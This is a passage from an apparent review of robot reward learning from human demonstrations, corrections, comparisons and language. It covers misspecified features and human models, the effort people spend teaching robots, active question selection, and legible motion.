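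### A reason the robot cannot represent

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that holds a cup and measures only the cup's distance from the table. A person pushes the robot's arm to turn the tilted cup upright, which also changes the arm's height a little. A standard learner treats this change in height as the purpose of the push. It adjusts the weight on height, and the robot starts moving up and down, although the person wanted to change the cup's angle.

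One remedy, first presented in 2018, is for the robot to estimate β instead of fixing it. A low β means that the person's input looks nearly random. If it looks that way under every set of weights the robot can express, the robot may be missing a feature. For full demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint probability distribution over 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When the probability is concentrated at the lowest values of β across all the weight vectors, the robot has reason to stop and ask.

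That calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing. For corrections, the robot instead works out the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions of a push (say seven, for an arm with seven joints), and λ is the model's penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower presses more or less straight down, so the two pushes nearly match. If λ is 1 and their squared sizes are 10 and 9.5, β̂ is 7. Someone who is turning the cup upright spends most of their force on something other than height. If their push also has a squared size of 10, but a push with a squared size of 3 would have changed the height just as much, β̂ is 0.5.

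From β̂ and the change in the features, the robot computes p, the probability that its features can explain the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this step on pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew. The weights then change as follows:

new θ = old θ − α·p·(Φ after the push − Φ as planned)

The minus sign is there because these weights apply to costs, where lower is better, and α sets the speed of learning. When p is 1, this is ordinary learning from corrections, and when p is 0, the robot ignores the push.

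Twelve people compared this method with a fixed β by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. None had used the arm before, and ten had technical backgrounds. In half of the tasks, the robot had the relevant feature, and the two methods did equally well. In the other half, it lacked that feature, and the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the intended behaviour. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method. But they did not find that the robot understood them better or did the task more as they wanted, and the method gives the robot no way to learn the missing feature.

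It also fails when two concerns overlap. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a path the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

The opposite mistake occurred with closeness to the table. The robot added up the distance along the whole path, so its ideal motion dropped at once and then skimmed the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the feature they were thinking of. It identified their aim clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations. A low β̂ can therefore mean that a feature is missing or badly defined, or, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge,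 that the human model is wrong. Adding features makes such problems harder to detect, because some combination of features will fit almost any single demonstration.

### Getting the features from the person

A robot's representation is the set of task aspects it takes into account. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes representation alignment as the study of how far two learning agents' representations agree. When reward is written as R = θ·φ, ordinary reward inference adjusts the weights θ, while representation alignment also tries to get the features φ right. Bobu and colleagues want researchers to work directly on the mismatch between human and robot representations, since people are the ultimate judges of what a robot does. Bobu's thesis treats representation alignment as a joint search in which people teach the robot features directly instead of leaving it to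 find them in task data.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that does this with words. FLEX uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights. A complaint about coffee near the laptop tells the robot what matters and why, whereas a demonstration is consistent with many sets of features. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the person's correction, a description of the task and the current features, and edits the list in three steps:

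1. **Add.** The model judges whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one and writes the code to measure it.
2. **Generalise.** It guesses the broader intention, such as protecting electronics, and extends the laptop feature to phones and similar devices.
3. **Mask.** It checks each feature in turn and drops any that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

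The developers compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE only adds features, MFE starts with an exhaustive list of features and only removes them, and USF has the language model rewrite the whole list in one go. The table gives some results from a small grid world with simulated demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| What the feature list needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
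|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| A broader feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fewer features | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| A new feature and fewer old ones | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| All three changes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

A simulated robot arm received five corrections in a row, with different objects at each stage. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the alternatives got worse as they accumulated spurious features.

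Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections to FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent, and higher than ALGAE for task performance and for avoiding unintended consequences. Differences in ease of use were not significant. Participants watched only simulated motion, because some of the alternatives made the arm move erratically. The developers then combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. This is good evidence that people's ordinary phrasing is clear enough for choosing features. It doesn't show whether someone sitting beside a moving arm would notice the problem and describe it in time.

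The choice of tasks also favoured the language model. Participants had to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass and china. Almost everyone shares these preferences, so a language model could guess them without being told. The developers concede that its common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive wishes, which an engineer's list is also most likely to omit. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about weights. If someone asks the arm to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX registers that the laptop matters but not that its weight should increase.

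### When the human model is wrong

Suppose now that the robot has every feature it needs. The person wants speed, but a stiff joint makes the short path hard to guide, so they take the long path twice. The robot doesn't know about the joint, so it repeats the earlier calculation and becomes 98 per cent confident that the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop. If the joint would have forced anyone onto the long path, the demonstrations are not evidence of what the person wants, and the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent. After three more long paths, the robot's confidence exceeds 99.99 per cent. The robot cannot detect this mistake by estimating β, because the long path fits the wrong hypothesis perfectly.

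The robot is wrong about the person's options, since it assumes that the person could easily have taken the short path. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors and found that they can be catastrophic.

Other errors concern how people plan. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead goes for a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. Across many simulated biases, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than changing from one bias to another did when the robot knew the bias. A person's bias is therefore much less of a problem if the robot models it correctly.

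Real people are harder to model than these simulated ones. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024) criticizes researchers for typically treating people as "oracles" without cognitive biases. It cites earlier work in which even expert pilots flew the same task so differently that learning a separate policy for each was more practical. People also improve with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model people's errors assume that the way people act stays fixed. Someone who learns to handle the stiff joint and switches to the short path may look to the robot as though they have changed their mind.

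### How much damage a small error does

No human model will be exact, so the third premise depends on whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it need not. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true weights are so far from the robot's estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. However, they construct this person by changing the behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observed, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice.

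They then look for a condition that rules out such cases. It is called strong log-concavity, and it roughly means that when an action loses appeal as a weight rises, raising the weight further never brings the action back into favour. If both the real person and the model satisfy it, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the average gap (KL divergence) between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, in the situations the person encounters. The constant c reflects how sharply the probability of an action changes with the weights. Halving the model error halves the bound.

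Such a bound can still be too loose to be useful. For people with false beliefs about physics, Hong and colleagues also limit the model error by an expression containing 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that term is 10,000. The bound also does not help with the stiff joint, because the model error there is already large.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning, both in grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Small errors in the robot's model of these people led to small errors in the reward it inferred. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers made the robot's model more like these players, its estimate of the pad's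 position improved steadily, which supports the claim that better human models give better reward estimates. But the robot had to infer only one number, and the "human" was a single program trained to imitate all ten players.

Skalse and Abate (2022) are more pessimistic about what a robot can recover, even from unlimited data, if it assumes noisy rationality. To correctly rank every possible way of behaving, the robot can be wrong only about β, and only if the reward can be rescaled freely. To find just the best behaviour, it needs the person to choose the best action more often than any other in every situation, and it must be right about the physics and the discount rate. A person with a stiff joint who usually takes the path they like less fails even this weaker test. A robot that assumes the person always chooses perfectly can't tolerate any error in its assumptions.

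In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can have almost identical weights yet recommend opposite behaviour if the weights are tiny and opposite in sign. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all behaviour the same way. On this measure, any error in the assumed discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is because bonuses that cancel exactly at one discount rate leave a small remainder at another, and since nothing limits the size of the bonuses, the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

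These conclusions differ largely because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single set of weights, and they average over the situations a person is likely to meet. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible rewards, but accept that restricting the set of rewards might remove the bad cases, as long as the true reward stays in the set. For a robot arm that weighs four measurements over a few seconds, Hong and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic. But while a short list of features protects against small errors in the human model, it is also more likely to omit something the person cares about.

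### What richer input leaves open

Skalse and Abate recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Choosing between two paths on a screen takes no effort at the joint, so the person with the stiff arm would tend to choose the short path. With β still at 2, one such answer lowers the robot's confidence from 98 per cent to 88, and a second returns it to even odds. The conflict between these answers and the demonstrations also suggests that something other than preference shaped the demonstrations. The person can resolve the matter faster by mentioning the joint, if the robot's model can represent that information. If a feature varied by accident in a demonstration, the robot can ask whether the person was indifferent to it or just not paying attention.

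Another response is to start with better guesses. A language model can supply a prior that people usually protect laptops, so the robot needs fewer demonstrations from each person. But the demonstrations are still just as ambiguous. *GIFT* (2026) warns that rewards learned with the help of language models often fit surface correlations in limited data, and so capture proxies for success instead of what the user wants.

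A sensible prior can also make a wrong human model more harmful. If the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the person wants to protect the laptop, a single long path caused by the stiff joint raises that to above 98 per cent. If the prior gives someone's unusual wish a probability of 1 per cent, two clear demonstrations, each as informative as a long path, raise it only to about 36 per cent. A third raises it to about 80 per cent, so the people whom the prior fits worst have to give the most demonstrations.

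## The effort of teaching a robot

A person who wants the mug carried in an unusual way may have to guide the robot arm three or four times before that preference becomes the robot's best guess. If guiding the arm is tiring or answering the robot's questions is tedious, the person may stop teaching it and accept a robot that is wrong about what they want. The fourth premise of the argument is that people can provide enough input without more effort than they are willing to make.

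Usability here means whether the intended users can teach the robot what they mean, how much time, attention and physical effort it takes, and whether they can do it without an expert present. Data efficiency measures only how many demonstrations or answers the robot needs. Researchers can measure it with simulated people, who don't get tired. But a real person may find ten hard questions more tiring than thirty easy ones, and even one demonstration may be too much for someone who can't lift their arms.

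### What each kind of input asks of a person

| Input | What the person has to do | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guide the arm through the whole motion | It takes bodily effort, and a successful motion may still teach badly |
| Push | React while the arm is moving | The person notices too late, or changes something they didn't mean to |
| Comparison | Watch two motions and pick one | The options look alike, and the questions go on for too long |
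| Ranking | Watch three or more motions and put them in order | There is more to watch and remember |
| Language | Say what was wrong or what they want | The words are vague, or the person can't easily speak or type |

Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, had people guide a robot arm carrying an object past an obstacle. They concede that a full demonstration takes more effort than the brief pushes Losey and colleagues used, but a demonstration also shows how fast the person wants the arm to move. Getting the path and timing right together is hard, so their system lets people demonstrate the two separately. Non-experts taught it their preferences in a few rounds and, unlike participants in most such studies, chose those preferences themselves.

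A demonstration that completes the task may still train a robot poorly. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first showed this in simulation, using scripted demonstrations that all succeeded. When the 30 demonstrations in a set shared the same path, grip angle and timing, robots trained on them grasped the object in 87.5 per cent of attempts. Success fell to 10 per cent when only the path varied, and to 2.5 per cent when only the grip angle or only the timing varied.

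They then recruited 20 novices. Half practised with an augmented-reality headset, which drew a tube around a good path, marked how to grip the object, and warned them when they moved too fast. The other half practised just as much without these cues. Afterwards everyone gave new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's set. The table shows how often the policies succeeded.

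| Task | Trained with cues | Practised without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

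The cued group had practised only on the prism, so they had learned something general about teaching. The other group made 90 practice demonstrations and taught no better afterwards, which suggests that owners may not become good teachers just by using their robots.

The training was demanding, though. Each person gave 240 demonstrations before the two-month follow-up, and Sun and colleagues report no measure of how tiring this was. Their robots copied motions instead of inferring a reward, and a robot that only has to estimate four weights should need far fewer examples. The headset also taught a path, grip and speed that experts chose, which is a problem if the robot is meant to learn personal preferences. Someone who has learned to stay inside the tube may be showing the robot the experts' route instead of their own.

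### How a robot chooses its questions

A choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. In active query selection, the robot therefore picks the question that it expects to teach it most. The method Bıyık describes scores each possible question by its information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second averages over the possible sets of weights θ, and is low when a person with any one of them would answer reliably. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer reliably, but whose answer the robot can't predict.

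Suppose the robot is again choosing between hypothesis A, that the person cares only about clearance from the laptop, and hypothesis B, that they care only about speed. The odds are even and β is 2.

| First route or second route? | Chance of picking the first if A | Chance if B | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance 1 and speed 0, or clearance 0 and speed 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
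| Clearance 0.6 and speed 0.4, or clearance 0.4 and speed 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 bits |
| Clearance 1 and speed 1, or clearance 0 and speed 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |

The middle question tests the same trade-off as the top one, but the routes are so similar that a person's answer would be mostly random. The bottom question is easy, but its answer is the same whichever hypothesis is true. According to Bıyık, choosing questions by information gain made learning about ten times as data-efficient as it was with earlier methods. The approach also gave the robot a rule for when to stop asking, and let people answer "about the same" when comparing two options.

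The most informative questions can be hard to answer in practice, even though they should in theory be easy. One reason is that the robot judges difficulty by its own model of the person. Someone who cares about equally for clearance and speed would have almost no preference between the options in even the best question in the table. Two routes can also differ a lot in the features the robot uses and still look much the same to the person watching.

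*Improving through Interaction* also points out that a robot tends to ask about mediocre options once it has nearly finished learning. By then, the informative questions are those between options that it scores equally, because it can't predict the answers. Suppose each feature now runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an average route, and the robot correctly estimates the weights at 0.6 for clearance and 0.4 for speed. A slow route with a clearance of 0.4 and a speed of −0.6 scores 0.24 − 0.24, or 0. The opposite route, with a clearance of −0.4 and a speed of 0.6, also scores 0, so asking the person to choose between them is informative. A route with a clearance of 0.6 and a speed of 0.4 would score 0.52, but the robot has no reason to show it. The person keeps seeing poor deliveries from a robot that could already make a good one, and may well conclude that it isn't learning.

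The paper's remedy, published in March 2026, is an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, a search method that generates options around its current best guess, has the person rank them, and moves the guess towards those ranked highest. The options improve over time but become more alike, so people find them harder to tell apart and rank them less reliably. CMA-ES-IG generates many candidates around the best guess, sorts them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each cluster. This keeps the options close to what the person seems to like but different enough to compare.

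In simulations with 100 artificial users and 30 rounds of ranking, plain information gain learned more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features to weigh, but less accurately with 16 or 32. At 32 features, information gain also took more than six seconds to choose each question, compared with about five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

Fourteen university students then taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot how to gesture happiness, sadness and anger. The students ranked three motions at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the robot's adaptation to them 5.18 with CMA-ES-IG, 4.69 with CMA-ES and 4.48 with information gain. CMA-ES-IG was also significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. The students ranked information gain last of the three methods. Yet the tasks had only four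 or six features, and information gain had been the most accurate method in that range in the basic simulations. People may therefore prefer a method that learns slightly less from each answer if they can see it improving.

The study did not measure whether the robots learned what participants wanted, since only the participants knew that. CMA-ES-IG uses the robot's features to measure how different two motions are, and those features may not match what people notice.

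### Saying it in words

A person giving a robot feedback in language has to watch only one motion and can choose which aspect of it to comment on. Bıyık reports that learning from language was almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, as learning from comparisons.

The saving matters most to people for whom every answer is physically tiring. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, designed a system for people with paralysis that turns spoken or typed comments into rules for an assistive robot. The rules cover the robot's speed, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far it stays from the person. The system works in four steps:

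1. A language model receives the person's comments, some clinical background, and a description of each phase of the task. It sorts the comments into the categories of a standard framework that occupational therapists use, which helps to separate, say, a physical difficulty from a need to feel safe.
2. From these categories it writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and the reason for them. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance, but a larger one when it approaches from the person's side, because the person said that this made them uncomfortable.
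3. It converts the rules into a decision tree for each setting, made up of yes-or-no questions.
4. The system repeats the process ten times. A second language model checks that each tree is well formed, and the system keeps the best set. If none of the ten is perfect, a human reviews the result.

The output is a list of rules that a user or therapist can read, where reward inference would produce a set of weights.

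Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, with an average age of 45, watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and then gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order. The researchers measured the time taken and used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding, effortful and frustrating a task is.

| | Questionnaire | Comparisons | Own words |
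|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | Stopped at 30 min | 6 min 16 s |
| Input | Chosen settings for seven situations | About 41 of 153 comparisons | 73 words on average |
| Workload | Low | High | Lower than comparisons on every scale |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. One participant was so tired after finishing the comparisons that it affected their ratings of the next method.

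The case for language over the questionnaire is much weaker. Speaking or typing took about two minutes longer. People rated language less mentally and physically demanding, but its average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to that one tired participant. They argue that questionnaires don't scale, because someone has to write a new one for every new thing the robot can do. That is reasonable, but for three settings a short questionnaire seems to work about as well.

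The comparisons were also a weak baseline, because participants had to work through every pair. Shankar and colleagues say that even well-chosen questions would demand too much of people with severe impairments, but they did not test this. A robot that chose its questions by information gain might have needed far fewer than 41.

Three occupational therapists judged the resulting rules safe and faithful to what participants had said, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them. But the robot never carried out those rules. In the videos participants watched, the robot drove and communicated by itself, but a person remotely operated its arm. Participants might have asked for more distance from an arm that sometimes fumbled than from one under skilled human control. The automatic check covers only the form of the trees, so a well-formed tree with the wrong speed would pass.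 Everyone in the study could speak or type, so it left out some of the people who find other kinds of teaching hardest.

### Learning without being taught

Teaching a robot would take the least effort if the robot learned from things the person does anyway. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) proposes that household robots should learn from what people do during a task, such as where they look, how they lay a table, or which of the robot's mistakes they correct. He argues that asking people about imagined situations in advance is burdensome and may not reveal what they want when they are doing the chore.

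In his method for learning from corrections, the person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. The robot keeps a score for each combination of object and place. After a correction, it lowers the score of the place it chose and raises the score of the place the person chose. The starting scores come from a larger model trained on many people's preferences.

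In simulation, this method learned about as well as retraining the large model after each episode, using a tiny fraction of the computation. That matters for usability because people have to wait while a robot retrains. When the simulated person's preferences suddenly changed, the method lost less accuracy at first than the alternatives, but in the largest task it recovered more slowly than the large model.

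Correcting a robot still takes work, however. With 25 objects and 25 places, the best starting model put only 41 per cent of objects where the person wanted them. At that rate, someone would have to move about 15 objects in the first round, and might reasonably prefer to do the job alone.

Newman also collected 995 table settings from 199 people online and had vision-and-language models predict a person's next table from their earlier ones. The best version that used only the ordinary inputs matched the real arrangement 67 per cent of the time at the loosest of three tolerances, the same as a human baseline, and 4 per cent of the time at the strictest. The 67 per cent figure may overstate the system's performance, because when the researchers randomly displaced objects on people's own tables by amounts within the loosest tolerance, only 17 per cent of people found the result acceptable.

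People's ordinary behaviour also varies a lot. A model that recognised small actions from eye movements was between 53 and 82 per cent accurate on people it had not seen in training, depending on the person. And people who aren't trying to teach give a robot weaker evidence, as the example of someone walking past the grass showed.

Newman acknowledges that what people do in the moment may conflict with what they value on reflection, as when someone who wants to be safe rides a motorcycle without a helmet. He tested his method with simulated corrections that were always right, and not on a physical robot. The method can represent where objects go and in what order, but not the path an arm takes to move them. For example, it could learn that the mug belongs beside the laptop, but not that the arm should carry the coffee around the laptop.

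### Teaching without an expert in the room

Research participants usually have someone nearby who can explain what went wrong, but robot owners will have to work it out alone. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that people teaching a robot typically can't see what it already knows.

Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, in *Teaching the Teacher*, presented in March 2026, tested whether software could stand in for the expert. Forty-eight people taught a robot arm to set a table and to mix potting soil. They first divided each task into skills, such as moving to a bucket or scooping, then guided the arm through each skill once, and finally combined the skills into recipes. All of them could replay what they had taught on the real arm. Some also got one or both of two further kinds of help:

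- A language model commented on their list of skills, for instance on whether the skills would also work for other tasks. It also looked at images of each demonstration and criticised it.
- An augmented-reality headset showed an animated robot performing the learned skill in the real room. It could show the same skill applied to as many as four objects at once, so that people could see whether it would carry over.

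When people had both the headset and the language model, their robots later completed an average of 56 per cent of the steps in their tasks. The average was about 32 per cent with only the headset, about 31 per cent with only the language model, and 19 per cent with neither. The advantage of having both held for new tasks and rearranged objects. People who had both also predicted their robot's performance more accurately than people who had neither.

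They also spent longer teaching than people who had only the headset or neither kind of help, although Moorman and colleagues had set out to test whether teaching time would fall. The extra time may be worthwhile if the robot then needs less correcting, but the study did not follow people long enough to find out. People who replayed skills more often on the real arm tended to report a higher workload, but replaying may not be the cause, since people whose lessons were going badly had more reason to replay them.

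The language model's comments on individual demonstrations did not make people better teachers, and they sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. Moorman and colleagues dropped the comments from their final design. But the group with both kinds of help had received them, so nobody has tested the exact design they recommend.

Even with the software, this was a single laboratory session of about two and a half hours, with tasks the researchers had chosen. *Train your robot in AR*, in which people freely taught a holographic robot in a virtual kitchen, notes that little research covers repeated, unscripted teaching. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) is a protocol for studying such teaching and contains no results.

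The researchers intend to recruit people who care for older adults and have no background in robotics or computer science, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours. The participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a research house at Georgia Tech, with no robotics expert giving them feedback. On the first visit, they will try to break tasks into skills and then watch videos of how an expert does it. On the second, they will teach assigned tasks with help from a language model, the headset and replays on the real arms. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. A comparison group will skip the first visit. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robots complete, how well participants predict this, and participants' workload, trust and willingness to use the system.

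The group with the extra visit will also get extra practice, so any advantage it has may not come from the videos. The researchers plan to adjust for this statistically. Practice could matter, because in earlier work they cite, people got better at guiding an arm over several sessions, unlike the uncued group in the study by Sun and colleagues. The teachers will be carers, not the older adults they look after. A carer may find it easy to teach a robot to set the table, but teach it an arrangement that the person who eats there doesn't want.

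## Robots that show what they have learned through motion and questions

Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee can see how it moves and what questions it asks, if any, but not the weights it has learned. The fifth premise of the argument is that people can see what the robot has inferred and correct it, so it matters how much of the robot's estimate they can work out from its behaviour alone.

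### Which cup the arm is reaching for

The goal is usually the easiest thing to read from a motion. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

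Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both into scores. They assume that observers expect the robot to be efficient, and that a cost C, such as the length of the path, captures what people mean by efficient. Then

predictability = exp(−C)

For legibility, the robot has to model what the observer would guess partway through the motion:

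P(goal | motion so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of continuing to that goal, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the motion began. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the motion, weighted toward the early part.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, one on each side of a point 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand. The arm is reaching for the right-hand cup, and each path has a penalty of 1 for every 10 centimetres of travel. The arm can move straight to the cup or pass through a point 20 centimetres forward and 15 to the right.

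| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |
| Halfway detour, if the goal is the right cup | 0 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Halfway detour, if the goal is the left cup | 4.4 cm | 15.8 cm |
| Observer's probability for the right cup | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The bent path is less predictable than the straight one but more legible. Animators also exaggerate movements to make them legible, but here the exaggeration follows from the mathematics without anyone programming it.

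With two goals, bending the path further keeps raising the legibility score, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost. They tested seven caps with 297 people and found that legibility rose at first as the cap increased, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated motion were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

Their main experiment, with 432 people, used videos of a moving dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the legible motions, though the effect was small. The direct motions matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five other people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One expected its big hand to knock over the other object, and another expected it to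 move one joint at a time. A robot therefore needs a model of each observer's expectations, which is the third premise's problem in reverse.

Legible motion may also be of little help to the mug's owner, who knows where the coffee is going and wants to know whether the arm will avoid the laptop. An exaggerated curve can even confuse the owner, because it changes the arm's distance from the laptop for reasons unrelated to the laptop. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, to make the goal clearer.

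*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) supports the idea that a robot's destination is often the wrong thing to convey. People who met a robot head-on in a hallway found the robot more demanding when it signalled its final destination than when it signalled which side it would pass on and adapted to them.

### Choosing situations that give the weights away

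Suppose the arm has correctly learned to give clearance from the laptop a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4. Its owner watches three deliveries, each with the laptop in a different place.

| Clearance gained by going round | Speed lost by going round | What the arm does | Weight on clearance that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Goes straight | Anything below 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Goes round | Above 0.5 |
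| 0.4 | 0.8 | Goes straight | Below 0.67 |

The first delivery shows almost nothing about the weights, because nearly any values would produce it. The other two together place the weight between 0.5 and 0.67, assuming the owner reasons perfectly.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, have the robot look for situations like the last two. This is reward inference with the roles reversed: the person infers θ from the robot's behaviour, and the robot chooses situations E₁ to Eₙ to maximise

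P(true θ | the robot's best paths in E₁, …, Eₙ)

The robot starts with no examples and adds whichever situation would raise this probability most. It stops after ten examples, or sooner if adding another wouldn't help.

The choice depends on the robot's model of how people learn. An exact observer rules out any weights for which the path shown would not be the best, as in the table. Huang and colleagues compared this observer with five approximate ones. Some of these rule weights out completely, while others only treat them as less likely. They also differ in whether they count a path as close to the best one because it has almost the same reward, runs nearby, or follows the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car.

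They tested these models with a simulated self-driving car on a highway and 191 people online, 30 of whom they excluded for inattention. Participants watched the chosen examples and then, in six new situations, picked which of four paths the car would take. The best results came from assuming that people rule out weights whose best path is far from the one they saw. Examples chosen this way worked significantly better than the single example that would be enough for an exact observer.

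The reward-based models did worst, although the differences between the three kinds of near miss were not quite significant. One of these models is mathematically the same as the noisily rational model, which robots commonly use to learn from people. The noisily rational model was therefore, if anything, a poor description of how people learn from robots.

The chosen examples had a less clear advantage over ordinary experience, since people who watched the car in eight random situations did not do significantly worse than those who saw the best set. One reason, Huang and colleagues found, was that people who had only seen the car merge in front of others assumed that it always would, and predicted the opposite case worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When the robot also made sure to show every strategy, its examples did beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant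 (p = 0.049, before any correction for multiple comparisons). The owner of the arm could make the same mistake after seeing only the second delivery, and conclude that the arm always goes round.

Later methods try to track what the person has understood. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses demonstrations by comparing them with what the person currently expects the robot to do. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, also test people along the way and adapt the next demonstrations to their answers. Compared with a baseline, this reduced the regret in people's test answers (the reward their choices would lose) by 43 per cent.

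A real arm has a difficulty that the simulated car did not. It can't put a laptop where it would reveal the most about what the robot has learned, so it has to wait until one is there, ask someone to move it, or show a simulation. The third delivery in the table, which reveals the limits of the robot's caution, also involves carrying hot coffee too close to a computer.

### Questions as a progress report

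A robot that learns from comparisons already shows people motions, two at a time. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out that the questions from which a robot learns most can mislead people about what it knows. Their robot is putting away dishes and knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them, so it offers one low path that ends at the stack and one high path that ends somewhere else. The person watching concludes that it doesn't know where to stack them either.

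Their remedy starts from a model of how people interpret questions. People expect the motions in a question to look like what the robot would currently do, and to vary where it is unsure. The robot summarises its own knowledge as z, the mean and spread of each feature across the motions it thinks might be best. It summarises each question in the same way, and assumes that

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖question's summary − z‖²)

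It then picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × P(true z | recent questions)

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood when it chooses questions. At zero, it asks questions only to learn, and at very high values, it asks them only to show what it has learned.

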